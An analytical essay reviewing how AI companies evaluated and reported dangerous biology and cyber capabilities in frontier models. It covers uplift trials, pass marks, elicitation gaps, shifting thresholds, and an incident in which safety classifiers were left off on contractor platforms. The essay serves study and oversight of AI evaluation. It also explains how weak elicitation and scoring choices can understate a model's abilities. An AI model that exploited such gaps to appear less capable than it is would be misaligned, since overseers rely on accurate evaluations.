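Stein-Perlman objected that o3 matched or beat the experts on every test that had an expert comparison, which hardly rules out a dangerous ability. This overstates o3's results on ProtocolQA. Only one version of o3 beat the median expert on that test, and OpenAI had trained it not to refuse and given it a web browser. No version reached the experts' consensus. OpenAI had also rewritten the test from multiple choice to make it harder and more realistic. The verdict could therefore be defended on the grounds that o3 did well at picking answers from a list but was usually worse than a typical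 scientist with a PhD when it had to work out for itself what had gone wrong in an experiment.

OpenAI didn't make that argument, and it wouldn't have been enough. The human comparisons came mostly from experts, while the threshold is about novices, who could get a lot of help from an adviser somewhat worse than a PhD scientist. To justify the verdict from the scores, OpenAI needed to estimate how much better a novice would do with o3 than without it, and to say how much better counts as "meaningful". An uplift trial could have provided the estimate, but none of the four tests was an uplift trial. OpenAI had also reused the phrase "on the cusp" from its earlier system card for deep research, its web research tool. It had now described two systems in a row this way, and readers couldn't tell how much further a model had to go.

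One scoring choice did hide some of o3's progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that o3 and its predecessor o1 both got 59% on the virology questions. OpenAI had asked for a single right answer to each question. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which wrote the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick out all the right answers. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Outsiders could see this difference only because SecureBio retested both models. The scoring choice probably didn't change the verdict, since 59% was already well above the human average.

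OpenAI gave a better reason for not rating o3 High in cybersecurity. It built two simulated networks for the model to break into, and o3 failed on both, even with hints, unless it was given part of the solution as code. OpenAI also argued that o3 could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles. With twelve attempts at each, o3 solved 59% of them. OpenAI wrote that it compares this figure with thresholds from its framework, but didn't give the thresholds. Deep research had solved 70% and was not rated High either, according to Stein-Perlman.

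OpenAI's risk ratings have since risen a long way, reaching Critical for Astra in cybersecurity. They have changed less for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* (2026) placed both of the models it covered below High.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the tasks of two to eight hours

In early 2025, Anthropic's threshold for AI research was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, or otherwise dramatically speed up the scaling of models. Anthropic said in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* that it could rule this out if the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The company thus stated the kind of reason that the o3 biology verdict lacked, and it also set pass marks.

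The main evidence was a set of 42 real programming problems that Anthropic estimated would each take an engineer more than an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23% on average, below the pass mark of 50%. Some problems may have taken less than two hours, so the set was if anything easier than the claim required, which makes the failure more convincing.

The way Anthropic counted attempts had the opposite effect. It averaged over single attempts, although it had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It had reasoned that someone could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds much more often. Under the older rule, the same model could have scored anywhere from 23% to about 93%, depending on how its successes were spread across the problems. The pass mark lies between these figures, and Anthropic didn't publish results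 for each problem, so readers can't tell whether the model would have passed.

Anthropic's choice is defensible, because it had defined the pass mark as *reliably* doing a majority of such tasks. Stein-Perlman had raised the point in an earlier post, where he acknowledged that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him. Still, the company had changed a rule that could have decided the result, without explaining the change.

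A second test was much closer. The model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file, and Anthropic would no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold if 20% of trials succeeded. Four of 30 trials (13%) succeeded, two short of that cutoff. With so few trials, the shortfall could easily be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 20% would get four or fewer successes about a quarter of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the result was close to the cutoff.

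The best-known evidence of under-elicitation comes from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, where the starting solution scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1. On four of these tasks, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for the previous model. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for that previous model on the same tasks, a gap from Anthropic's score about ten times as large as the one Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic explained only that its infrastructure differed from METR's, so the scores were "not directly comparable". Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allowed that there might be a good reason for it.

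METR also combines attempts differently, which weakens that inference. When Google DeepMind switched to METR's method for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reported score rose from about 0.15 to more than 0.7. The scoring method might therefore explain much of the gap between 0.21 and 0.51, with poor elicitation explaining the rest. Anthropic could have told readers how much each contributed, which they couldn't work out themselves.

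On biology, Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. It had registered some pass marks in advance, which is good practice, but at least one was oddly high. The model had to match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions about biological weapons. A model exactly as good as the experts would beat them on only about half the questions, so it would fail unless it tied on many of the others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat them on 17. Anthropic kept some other biology thresholds and results private because it considered them too sensitive, but it shared its complete assessment with outside testing partners.

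Anthropic warned in the same document that its next model might well need stronger safeguards. Three months later it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the biology threshold, and by 2026 it judged that its models had reached the current version of that threshold. It has stopped relying on tests like these to assess AI research ability, as newer models score at or near the maximum on them.

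### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the alert that went off

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. The fullest early account is the May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), where the company said a detailed technical report would follow once the model series was generally available.

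Google DeepMind's framework sets capability thresholds called critical capability levels. Its staff don't test for these directly, but use an alert threshold set "significantly below" each one. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical capability level.

Suppose the real threshold corresponded to 60% on some test and models gained at most 20 points between rounds. An alert threshold of 40% would then be low enough, because a model just under it would still be below 60% at the next round. If models could gain 30 points, a model could start below the alert threshold and pass the real one before anyone tested again. The method therefore depends on steady progress, which Google DeepMind calls approximate continuity. Barnett and Thiergart had argued a few months earlier that developers can't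 robustly justify this assumption, because nobody has a method for predicting the size of the gap, if any, between an early sign of an ability and the dangerous ability itself.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for "Cyber Uplift" before Google DeepMind thought the real threshold was near. Cyber Uplift concerns help that cuts the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. On a new set of hacking challenges, the model solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. When an updated model came out in May, staff repeated some of the cybersecurity tests. The model again solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, and staff concluded that it was below the real threshold. They didn't repeat the tests in other areas, where the March version hadn't set off an alert.

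Once a model passes the alert threshold, the safety margin is gone, so Google DeepMind needed a separate argument that the model was below the real threshold. It argued that the model still failed most of the hard challenges, which represent real attacks. But the real threshold is about helping human attackers, and the company wrote that even partly automating the skills it tested could reduce the resources an attack needs. A model that solves a third of the hard challenges might save a skilled attacker a lot of work. Google DeepMind didn't publish the alert threshold, the score that would have meant reaching the real threshold, or the number of attempts the model got at each challenge, so outsiders couldn't judge its interpretation of the results or the effort it put into testing.

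For biology, Google showed scores on six multiple-choice tests and compared them only with older Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On the virology test, this comparison favors Gemini because the experts had taken the harder format. Google reasoned that a low score would make serious harm less likely, while a high score proves little. For its verdict, it relied on experts who had read the model's answers to open-ended questions and found that the model did not "consistently or completely" get a user past the key bottlenecks.

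Google published hardly any of the evidence behind this explanation. The explanation also sets a stricter standard than the threshold, which requires only that the model can "significantly assist" someone with few resources. A model could help significantly without being consistent or complete. Whoever chose the stricter wording made the threshold harder to reach, and the multiple-choice scores had little effect on the outcome.

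The RE-Bench correction is odder still, because the table in the May version gives Gemini's score as 0.73, recalculated with METR's method, while the text still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance. Google concluded that the model had not reached its thresholds for AI research on the grounds that its *median* performance was poor, so a nearly fivefold increase in the reported score did not change the verdict. Google's Responsibility and Safety Council, which made the release decisions, could reasonably have reached the same conclusion from either number, but a reader who saw only one would have judged the model's ability very differently from a reader who saw only the other.

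Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold. Google again judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below the critical level itself, according to the extract in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. In April 2026 the company added a formal lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. It covers significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level.

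### How the companies answer, and whether it matters

The companies have partly addressed these problems. OpenAI wrote several times in its o3 card that its results were lower bounds and that better scaffolds or further training could bring out more capability. The caveat is honest, but it weakens the verdict. Google checked samples of its test runs for errors and cheating and described what it had looked at.

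Secrecy is a more serious defence. A full description of a biology test might help an attacker, and elicitation methods can be commercially valuable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorted such information by sensitivity in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025). It recommended publishing key findings, study limitations and examples of test tasks, but sharing fully specified threats, in-depth methods and detailed interpretation of results only within trusted networks. Under this guidance, companies could withhold from the public how they got from scores to a verdict, which is what Stein-Perlman most wanted to see. There seems to be little reason to withhold all of it, since a statement such as "We would have rated the model High if it had beaten the median expert on this test" would not help an attacker.

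Asking companies for better elicitation is a larger request. In *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed what companies had disclosed about their elicitation by July 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had both tested versions of their models without the usual refusals, but neither reported fine-tuning a model on the domain or task being tested. The omission is notable because, in experiments, training has been the most reliable way to recover hidden abilities.

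Stein-Perlman wrote that good tests are better than nothing, but he didn't expect the results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions, partly because he found their safety frameworks weak or vague. He was also unsure that the tests did much to inform governments. If he is right, the staff who choose the tests have less influence than they seem to, because leaders would release the model anyway.

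Later events are some evidence against this. Within about three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their strongest models might have dangerous biology capabilities, as Stein-Perlman recounts in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. With that change in verdict, their case for safety came to depend on filters that block harmful answers and on security that stops extremists from stealing the model. The test scores didn't necessarily cause the change, since by then the models were strong enough that "we can't rule it out" was the easier position to hold.

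### Two proposals for better reports

Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to fix the problem before a company draws any conclusion. A developer would publish and justify every assumption behind its tests, such as the assumption that its testers had drawn out the model's full ability. Outside experts would review the justifications. Development would have to stop if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. Companies could still run tests whose assumptions they couldn't justify, but they couldn't use the results to argue that a model is safe.

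For o3, the proposal would have forced OpenAI to explain why a model that fails ProtocolQA can't help a novice. But Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, especially for models that might cause harm on their own. A regulator who took the proposal literally would have to halt a great deal of AI development. Supporters may intend that, but it makes the proposal much harder to adopt than a reporting rule.

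*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out 28 criteria for scoring reports on chemical and biological question sets. The criteria cover the threat, the construction of the test, elicitation, results, human comparisons and interpretation, and were drawn up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for meeting only a stated minimum. The information must be in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for a human baseline that readers have to find elsewhere. The company can leave out sensitive details without penalty if it shares them with an independent body that vouches for them.

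Several criteria address Stein-Perlman's complaints. For full credit, a company must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, why, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In one sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting, because novices score 60%. A higher score would be minor evidence of danger and would lead to more tests. Two other criteria cover what evidence would have changed the overall conclusion and any notable disagreements over how to interpret the results. Reporting those disagreements could show outsiders whether the staff had been divided before the executives signed.

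STREAM covers only the reporting, so a company could score full marks with a poor test and a mistaken verdict if it described both fully. This limits what the standard can achieve but makes it easier for companies to accept.

Reed and colleagues applied it to the reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, the successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, and the team then sent its assessments to the companies' safety teams for objections. The best-reported test in the o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report. Of the 23 criteria that the team compared across reports, 16 had been at least partly met by at least one company, so companies could make much of the improvement by copying each other. None of the three reports gave an example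 question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what would have changed its conclusion. The missing example questions are hard to excuse on grounds of secrecy, since the industry's own guidance had listed task examples as publishable.

### Reporting in 2026

Reed and colleagues asked others to repeat the exercise on newer models. Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of 2026 system cards against STREAM, so the evidence on compliance is piecemeal.

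Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 covers the details of individual tests fairly well, but the company still didn't say which combination of results would have reversed the verdict. Reed and colleagues found the same gap in Anthropic's 2025 report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming. But it also finds that the updated frameworks it discusses, from five companies, sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

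OpenAI reported in its August update that it now tests the models' capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, "to get an upper bound of capabilities". This is an improvement, but the results are still lower bounds on what the models can do.

The frameworks behind the cards also fall well short, but as with STREAM, companies could improve a lot using existing practices. Stelling (2025) calculated in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 51%, almost three times the median.

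Outside evaluators now supply some of the missing detail. SecureBio publishes its own reports on models it has tested before release, including GPT-5.5, under a shared standard for independent evaluators. In a 2026 assessment of an OpenAI model, SecureBio gave the number of virology questions (322), explained what they measure and compared the model with human specialists. It also warned that the specialists often answered only some of the questions, so even this comparison is rough.

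## Anthropic's biology thresholds from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos 5.2

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stronger set of safeguards than the level 2 set it had used for all its earlier models. Its policy at the time required level 3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had this ability, but could not rule it out, so it applied level 3 as a precaution.

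In practice, this meant adding classifiers and tightening security, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The classifiers are separate AI models that read conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of harmful biology. The security measures were meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model. By September 2026 Anthropic was saying outright that its latest model had the corresponding ability. The harder question by then was whether its models had crossed a higher threshold, for novel weapons, where Anthropic has been slower to take precautions.

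### The Opus 4 uplift trial

The most direct evidence on Opus 4 came from an uplift trial described in the model's system card. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Anthropic found the participants through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic.

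| Group | Average score | Uplift over control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Under Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, within the acceptable range, and every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic nevertheless decided that 2.53 was "sufficiently close" to the 2.8 limit that it could not rule out that the model had reached the biology threshold. It did rule this out for Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time.

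The uplift multiple depends on the control group as much as on the model. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same score with Opus 4 would have given a multiple of 2.8. In a group of nine, one person scoring about 23 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

The control group's average of 25% also capped the possible uplift at 4 times, since nobody can score more than 100%. Even if everyone using Opus 4 had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been below the mark for significant additional risk, so the trial could at most have left concerns unresolved.

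Chance also matters in groups this small. If the ±13 points describe how much individual scores varied, and each group had nine people, each average would have a standard error of 13/√9, or about 4.3 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the uplift would then run from 1.8 to 3.6 times, with the 2.8 mark well inside it. If the ±13 points are already the uncertainty in the average, the interval is much wider.

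The measured uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which runs such tests, chose the internet because it is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. More generally, the company measured success against what people could do with the tools of 2023. But an attacker in May 2025 could also have used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an uplift of 1.53 times. Compared with that model, Opus 4's uplift was only about 1.65 times.

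Anthropic's choice is more cautious, and it seems right for a threshold about total risk. A company that compared each model only with the previous one could release three in a row that each multiplied the risk by 1.65. Together they would multiply it by about 4.5, even though no single release came near 2.8.

Deloitte had also updated the rubric since the trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 1.53 is that model's figure under the new version. Anthropic did not include the rubric in the card, so readers can't tell how much credit a plan got for steps that were partly right.

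### Shown to be dangerous, or not shown to be safe

Anthropic's policy could require the stronger safeguards without proof that a model was dangerous. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, they applied if a model had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

This rule can reverse a verdict without any change in the data. With the rough interval of 1.8 to 3.6 times, a company that adds safeguards only after showing that the uplift exceeds 2.8 would do nothing, because the true figure could be 1.8. A company that adds safeguards unless it has shown that the uplift is below 2.8 would have to act, because the true figure could be 3.6. The rule also affects how hard a company tries to measure the danger, because weak tests rarely prove anything. They suit a company that needs proof of danger before it acts, while a company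 that needs proof of safety has a reason to improve its tests. A month before Opus 4, OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold for biology based on scores that did little to rule that threshold out.

Anthropic's other evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have counted towards ruling the threshold out, and a score above 80% as evidence that the model had reached it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, with five attempts at each. On the 33 questions about biological weapons, it did no better than earlier models and beat experts on 17, short of the mark of 27. Anthropic considered those scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

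Anthropic treated Sonnet 4 more leniently. The model scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation. Its uplift trial used an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic still ruled the threshold out, noting that Sonnet 4 was below the mark for having reached it. The company planned more testing but did not expect its conclusion to change. That may well be correct, since the trial's uplift of 1.70 times is far below 2.8. But on the virology tasks, Anthropic was now asking whether the model had been shown to be dangerous instead of whether danger could be ruled out.

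The wording of the threshold also varied. In the system card, it covers significant help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while a footnote in the report on level 3 uses "obtaining, producing, or deploying". Under the "or" wording, help with a single stage is enough, so the increased risk that Deloitte's specialists found in parts of the process suggests that the model meets the threshold, whereas under the "and" wording, the errors in the other parts are evidence that it does not.

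The pass marks later changed. In 2025, a model reached the mark on the DNA-screening test if it succeeded for at least one pathogen with a design that evaded several screening methods. The September 2026 mark required success for all ten pathogens. Claude Mythos 5.1 failed with one success, which might have been enough under the earlier rule.

The details of the Opus 4 tests probably mattered little, because Anthropic had largely made its decision beforehand. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its leaders decided as a precaution to put level 3 safeguards on the next frontier model, even if the company had not yet determined that they were necessary. They wanted to have the protections ready early and to practice refining them. A reassuring trial would probably not have changed how Opus 4 was launched, though Anthropic said it might return to level 2 if it later found that the model was below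 the threshold. Of the cases so far, this is the best evidence that leaders make the decision and staff inform it.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon took the same precautionary position on biology. But such a rating only protects people if the safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 contractors had around 133 million exchanges with its models. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. It still revised its rating of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", and said that other similar problems were now more likely to exist.

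### The higher threshold and its wording

Anthropic's next threshold concerns attackers with more money and skill. In May 2025 the company said a model would reach it if it could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, for instance in designing novel weapons. The company judged that Opus 4 was far below this threshold.

Six months later, Anthropic was less sure of its judgement on Claude Opus 4.5. In an expert uplift trial, participants using the model scored substantially higher than with earlier models and made fewer critical errors. They still made enough critical errors that their protocols would not have worked, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though it admitted that this was "less clear" than it would like. One reason was that it did not know exactly what to look for. By then it described the threshold as raising a second-tier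 state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one, and it knew little about such programmes, partly because it lacked access to restricted information.

For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic ran a trial on creative biology problems as well as one on virology protocols. It repeated its warning that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and again judged that this one had not.

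In the Opus 4 trial, too, everyone who used the model made critical errors and the result was unclear, yet Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards. With Opus 4.5, however, it treated continuing critical errors as a reason not to. The two thresholds involve different attackers, so the same kind of error need not matter equally for both.

The difference may also arise because it is much easier to be cautious when the safeguards already exist. Anthropic had prepared its level 3 safeguards before Opus 4 came out. But governments would have reason to steal a model that could help state programmes, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review, notes that the company's defences do not cover the most sophisticated state attackers. Anthropic says no leading developer can currently stop such attackers.

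In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic treated known and novel weapons as separate threats, which its policy now calls CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic has since updated the threshold for novel weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote in August that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold.

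The verdict may therefore have depended on the new wording. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That is very close to the old wording, "significantly help", though not identical, because a model could speed up a laboratory's work without bringing a catastrophic new weapon within reach. The verdict is hard to defend under the old wording but fairly easy to defend under the new one, since a model can be extremely useful to experts without being able to replace one.

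The change has some merit. "Significantly help" is vague, and a model that saves scientists time on everything will eventually save time on weapons research too. If the main obstacle to a novel weapon is that very few people know how to design one, it makes sense to ask whether a model can substitute for those people.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that path. He also objects to changing thresholds as models approach them. Companies were originally supposed to agree in advance what they would do if a model reached a threshold, and that agreement means little if they can move the threshold. He would let a company relax a rule on good evidence, but he thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is, especially when a decision is pending. He also expects companies to respond sensibly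 to a model that is obviously risky but falls technically short of a threshold.

The people who ran the biology tests may have asked for the new wording, but changes to the policy need the board's approval.

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

In August, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. The rating draws on a chain of probabilities, which Mowshowitz goes through. Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given threat actor attempts such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and, if it succeeds, a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the weapon is used, deliberately or accidentally.

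Multiplying the three high figures gives 1 in 500 per decade for each actor, and the low ones give 1 in 200,000. With ten such actors, the totals would be about 1 in 50 and 1 in 20,000, which match the overall estimates that Mowshowitz reports. The high estimate is 400 times the low one. He thinks several of the inputs are too low, and points out that the chance of success should depend on how much help AI provides. That dependence connects the tests to the risk, and it is the part of the calculation that most needs evidence.

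The verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September depended mostly on expert opinion. Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 mainly because it fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably had not crossed the threshold, but finds the basis for that conclusion thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

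The reviewers also suspect that an automated test of biological sequence design failed to draw out the model's full ability. Human participants had two to three hours, which would cost $300 to $750 at the salaries the reviewers quote. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. More tokens might have raised its score.

Mowshowitz is sceptical of the emphasis on strategic judgement. An attacker may have a good strategy but lack one piece of technical knowledge, which a model with poor judgement could still supply. A test that asks a model to plan a whole project therefore measures its weakest skill, when a real team might need only the help it is best at giving.

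In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons either. Mowshowitz agreed, but he doubted that tests like these would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic has seen its models gradually become more useful to experts while still making serious mistakes. If those mistakes keep a model below the threshold, a new model that no longer makes them could cross it with little warning.

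### Does precaution overstate the danger?

Some evidence suggests that the models of 2025 were less useful to would-be attackers than their precautionary ratings imply. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

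This result is relevant to the lower threshold, which concerns people with basic training, and to models of roughly Opus 4's generation. It provides little evidence about CB-2, where the attackers already have expertise, or about Mythos 5.2.

It is also compatible with Anthropic's own trial. Anthropic's participants wrote plans, while the laboratory participants had to carry out procedures by hand. A model could greatly improve someone's plan without improving their laboratory skills. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that written trials are much weaker proxies for real attacks, and that it was unsure how uplift on a test translates to the real world. It still used a similar threshold for the written trial, to be conservative. If practical skill is the main obstacle, the written trial made Opus 4 look more dangerous than it was.

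Not everyone thinks tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually pick up by practice, is the main obstacle. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments that rely on it as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Some of the experts Anthropic surveyed also thought people overstate this barrier.

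A trial with 153 people can also miss a fairly large effect. Suppose that half of them had AI help and that 10% of the others completed the tasks. For the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, the AI group's true success rate would have to be about 27%, an uplift of 2.7 times, which is almost the same as Anthropic's threshold. If half the people without AI succeeded, a rise to about 72% would be enough. So when few people succeed unaided, a trial of this size can easily miss an uplift that Anthropic would find worrying. The result does not show whether the models were dangerous or safe, so the judgment also depends on which of the two has to be proven.

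Anthropic's August report cites a study of 2025 models that measured an uplift of 1.42 times. Mowshowitz is not very worried by an uplift of that size. He would worry about one closer to 10 times, and most of all about people becoming able to do things they previously could not do at all. A multiple is a poor measure of that last change, because if nobody in the control group succeeds, it is infinite or undefined, however few people succeed with the model's help.

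Knowledge tests don't settle whether a model is dangerous either. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests related to biological risk. Epoch AI counted the image-based virology test as an exception, but Anthropic had already called that test saturated in May 2025, because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the human experts.

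Precaution has drawbacks, and many of them fall on scientists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. It kept the blocks on work that could be used for good or harm, such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that the original safeguards had stopped a lot of harmless research.

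Anthropic estimates, however, that even a 1% annual chance of an event as harmful as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. WDBO, a news outlet, reports that Anthropic found unnamed actors trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. A trial of ordinary novices also provides little evidence about the most capable and persistent users.

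The Opus 4 decision holds up reasonably well because Anthropic claimed only that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Its September 2026 statement that Mythos 5.1 *has* the ability to help with known weapons is a stronger claim and needs stronger evidence. The laboratory trial can't refute that claim, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. A larger trial of the same kind with a current model could test it much better than another plan-writing exercise.

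## OpenAI's cybersecurity rating of GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, a level it had given no earlier model. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no "definitive evidence" either way. Chief executive Sam Altman was less careful, posting that this was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

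Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had rated the previous model in the series, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High. The two models scored almost the same on two of the three tests behind the rating, so a small difference in how staff set up or scored those tests could have changed either model's rating.

### One threshold, three tests

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is rated High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

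To make this measurable, staff studied past incidents that had caused severe harm by either route. They concluded that each one had required three skills, and they matched a test to each skill:

| Skill | Test | What the model must do | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced flaws | Professional capture-the-flag | Solve hacking puzzles by retrieving a hidden piece of text | pass@12, from 16 attempts |
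| Consistency | CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications | Average of single attempts, 3 per task |
| Carrying out a whole attack | Cyber Range | Reach an attacker's goal in a simulated network | A scenario counts as passed if 1 of 16 attempts succeeds |

OpenAI said that excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, because each test is easier or narrower than real operations. The puzzles test isolated skills along paths set in advance. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whose flaws matter less to a serious attacker than flaws in an operating system. The simulated networks have no defenders who might notice the attack and little of the clutter that makes a real network confusing.

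Under this rule, failing one test places a model below High, but passing all three doesn't settle whether it is High. OpenAI applied the High safeguards in that case as a precaution. This seems like a reasonable way to use imperfect tests, but it only works if High capability really does require passing all three. Each extra test gives a model another chance to fail, so a model with an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests would pass all three only 51% of the time.

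The rule is also stricter than the threshold it stands for. Under the threshold, a model that can automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws is High, even if it can do nothing else. Under the rule, OpenAI would rate that model below High if it couldn't also carry out a whole attack in the simulated networks. OpenAI justifies this by saying that past attackers needed all three skills. But an attacker with a cheap model may make up for poor consistency by trying again. OpenAI replies that repeated attempts cost money and that defenders have systems that look for attacks on a large scale.

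### The choices inside the tests

OpenAI described its methods in enough detail to show which way many of the choices pushed:

| Choice | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|
| An in-house expert sorted the puzzles by difficulty, and only the "professional" ones count | Could go either way |
| Twelve attempts at each puzzle | Raises it |
| Single attempts on CVE-Bench | Lowers it |
| No description of the flaw and no source code on CVE-Bench | Lowers it |
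| 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks | Unknown |
| Refusals count as successes when staff judge thresholds | Raises it |

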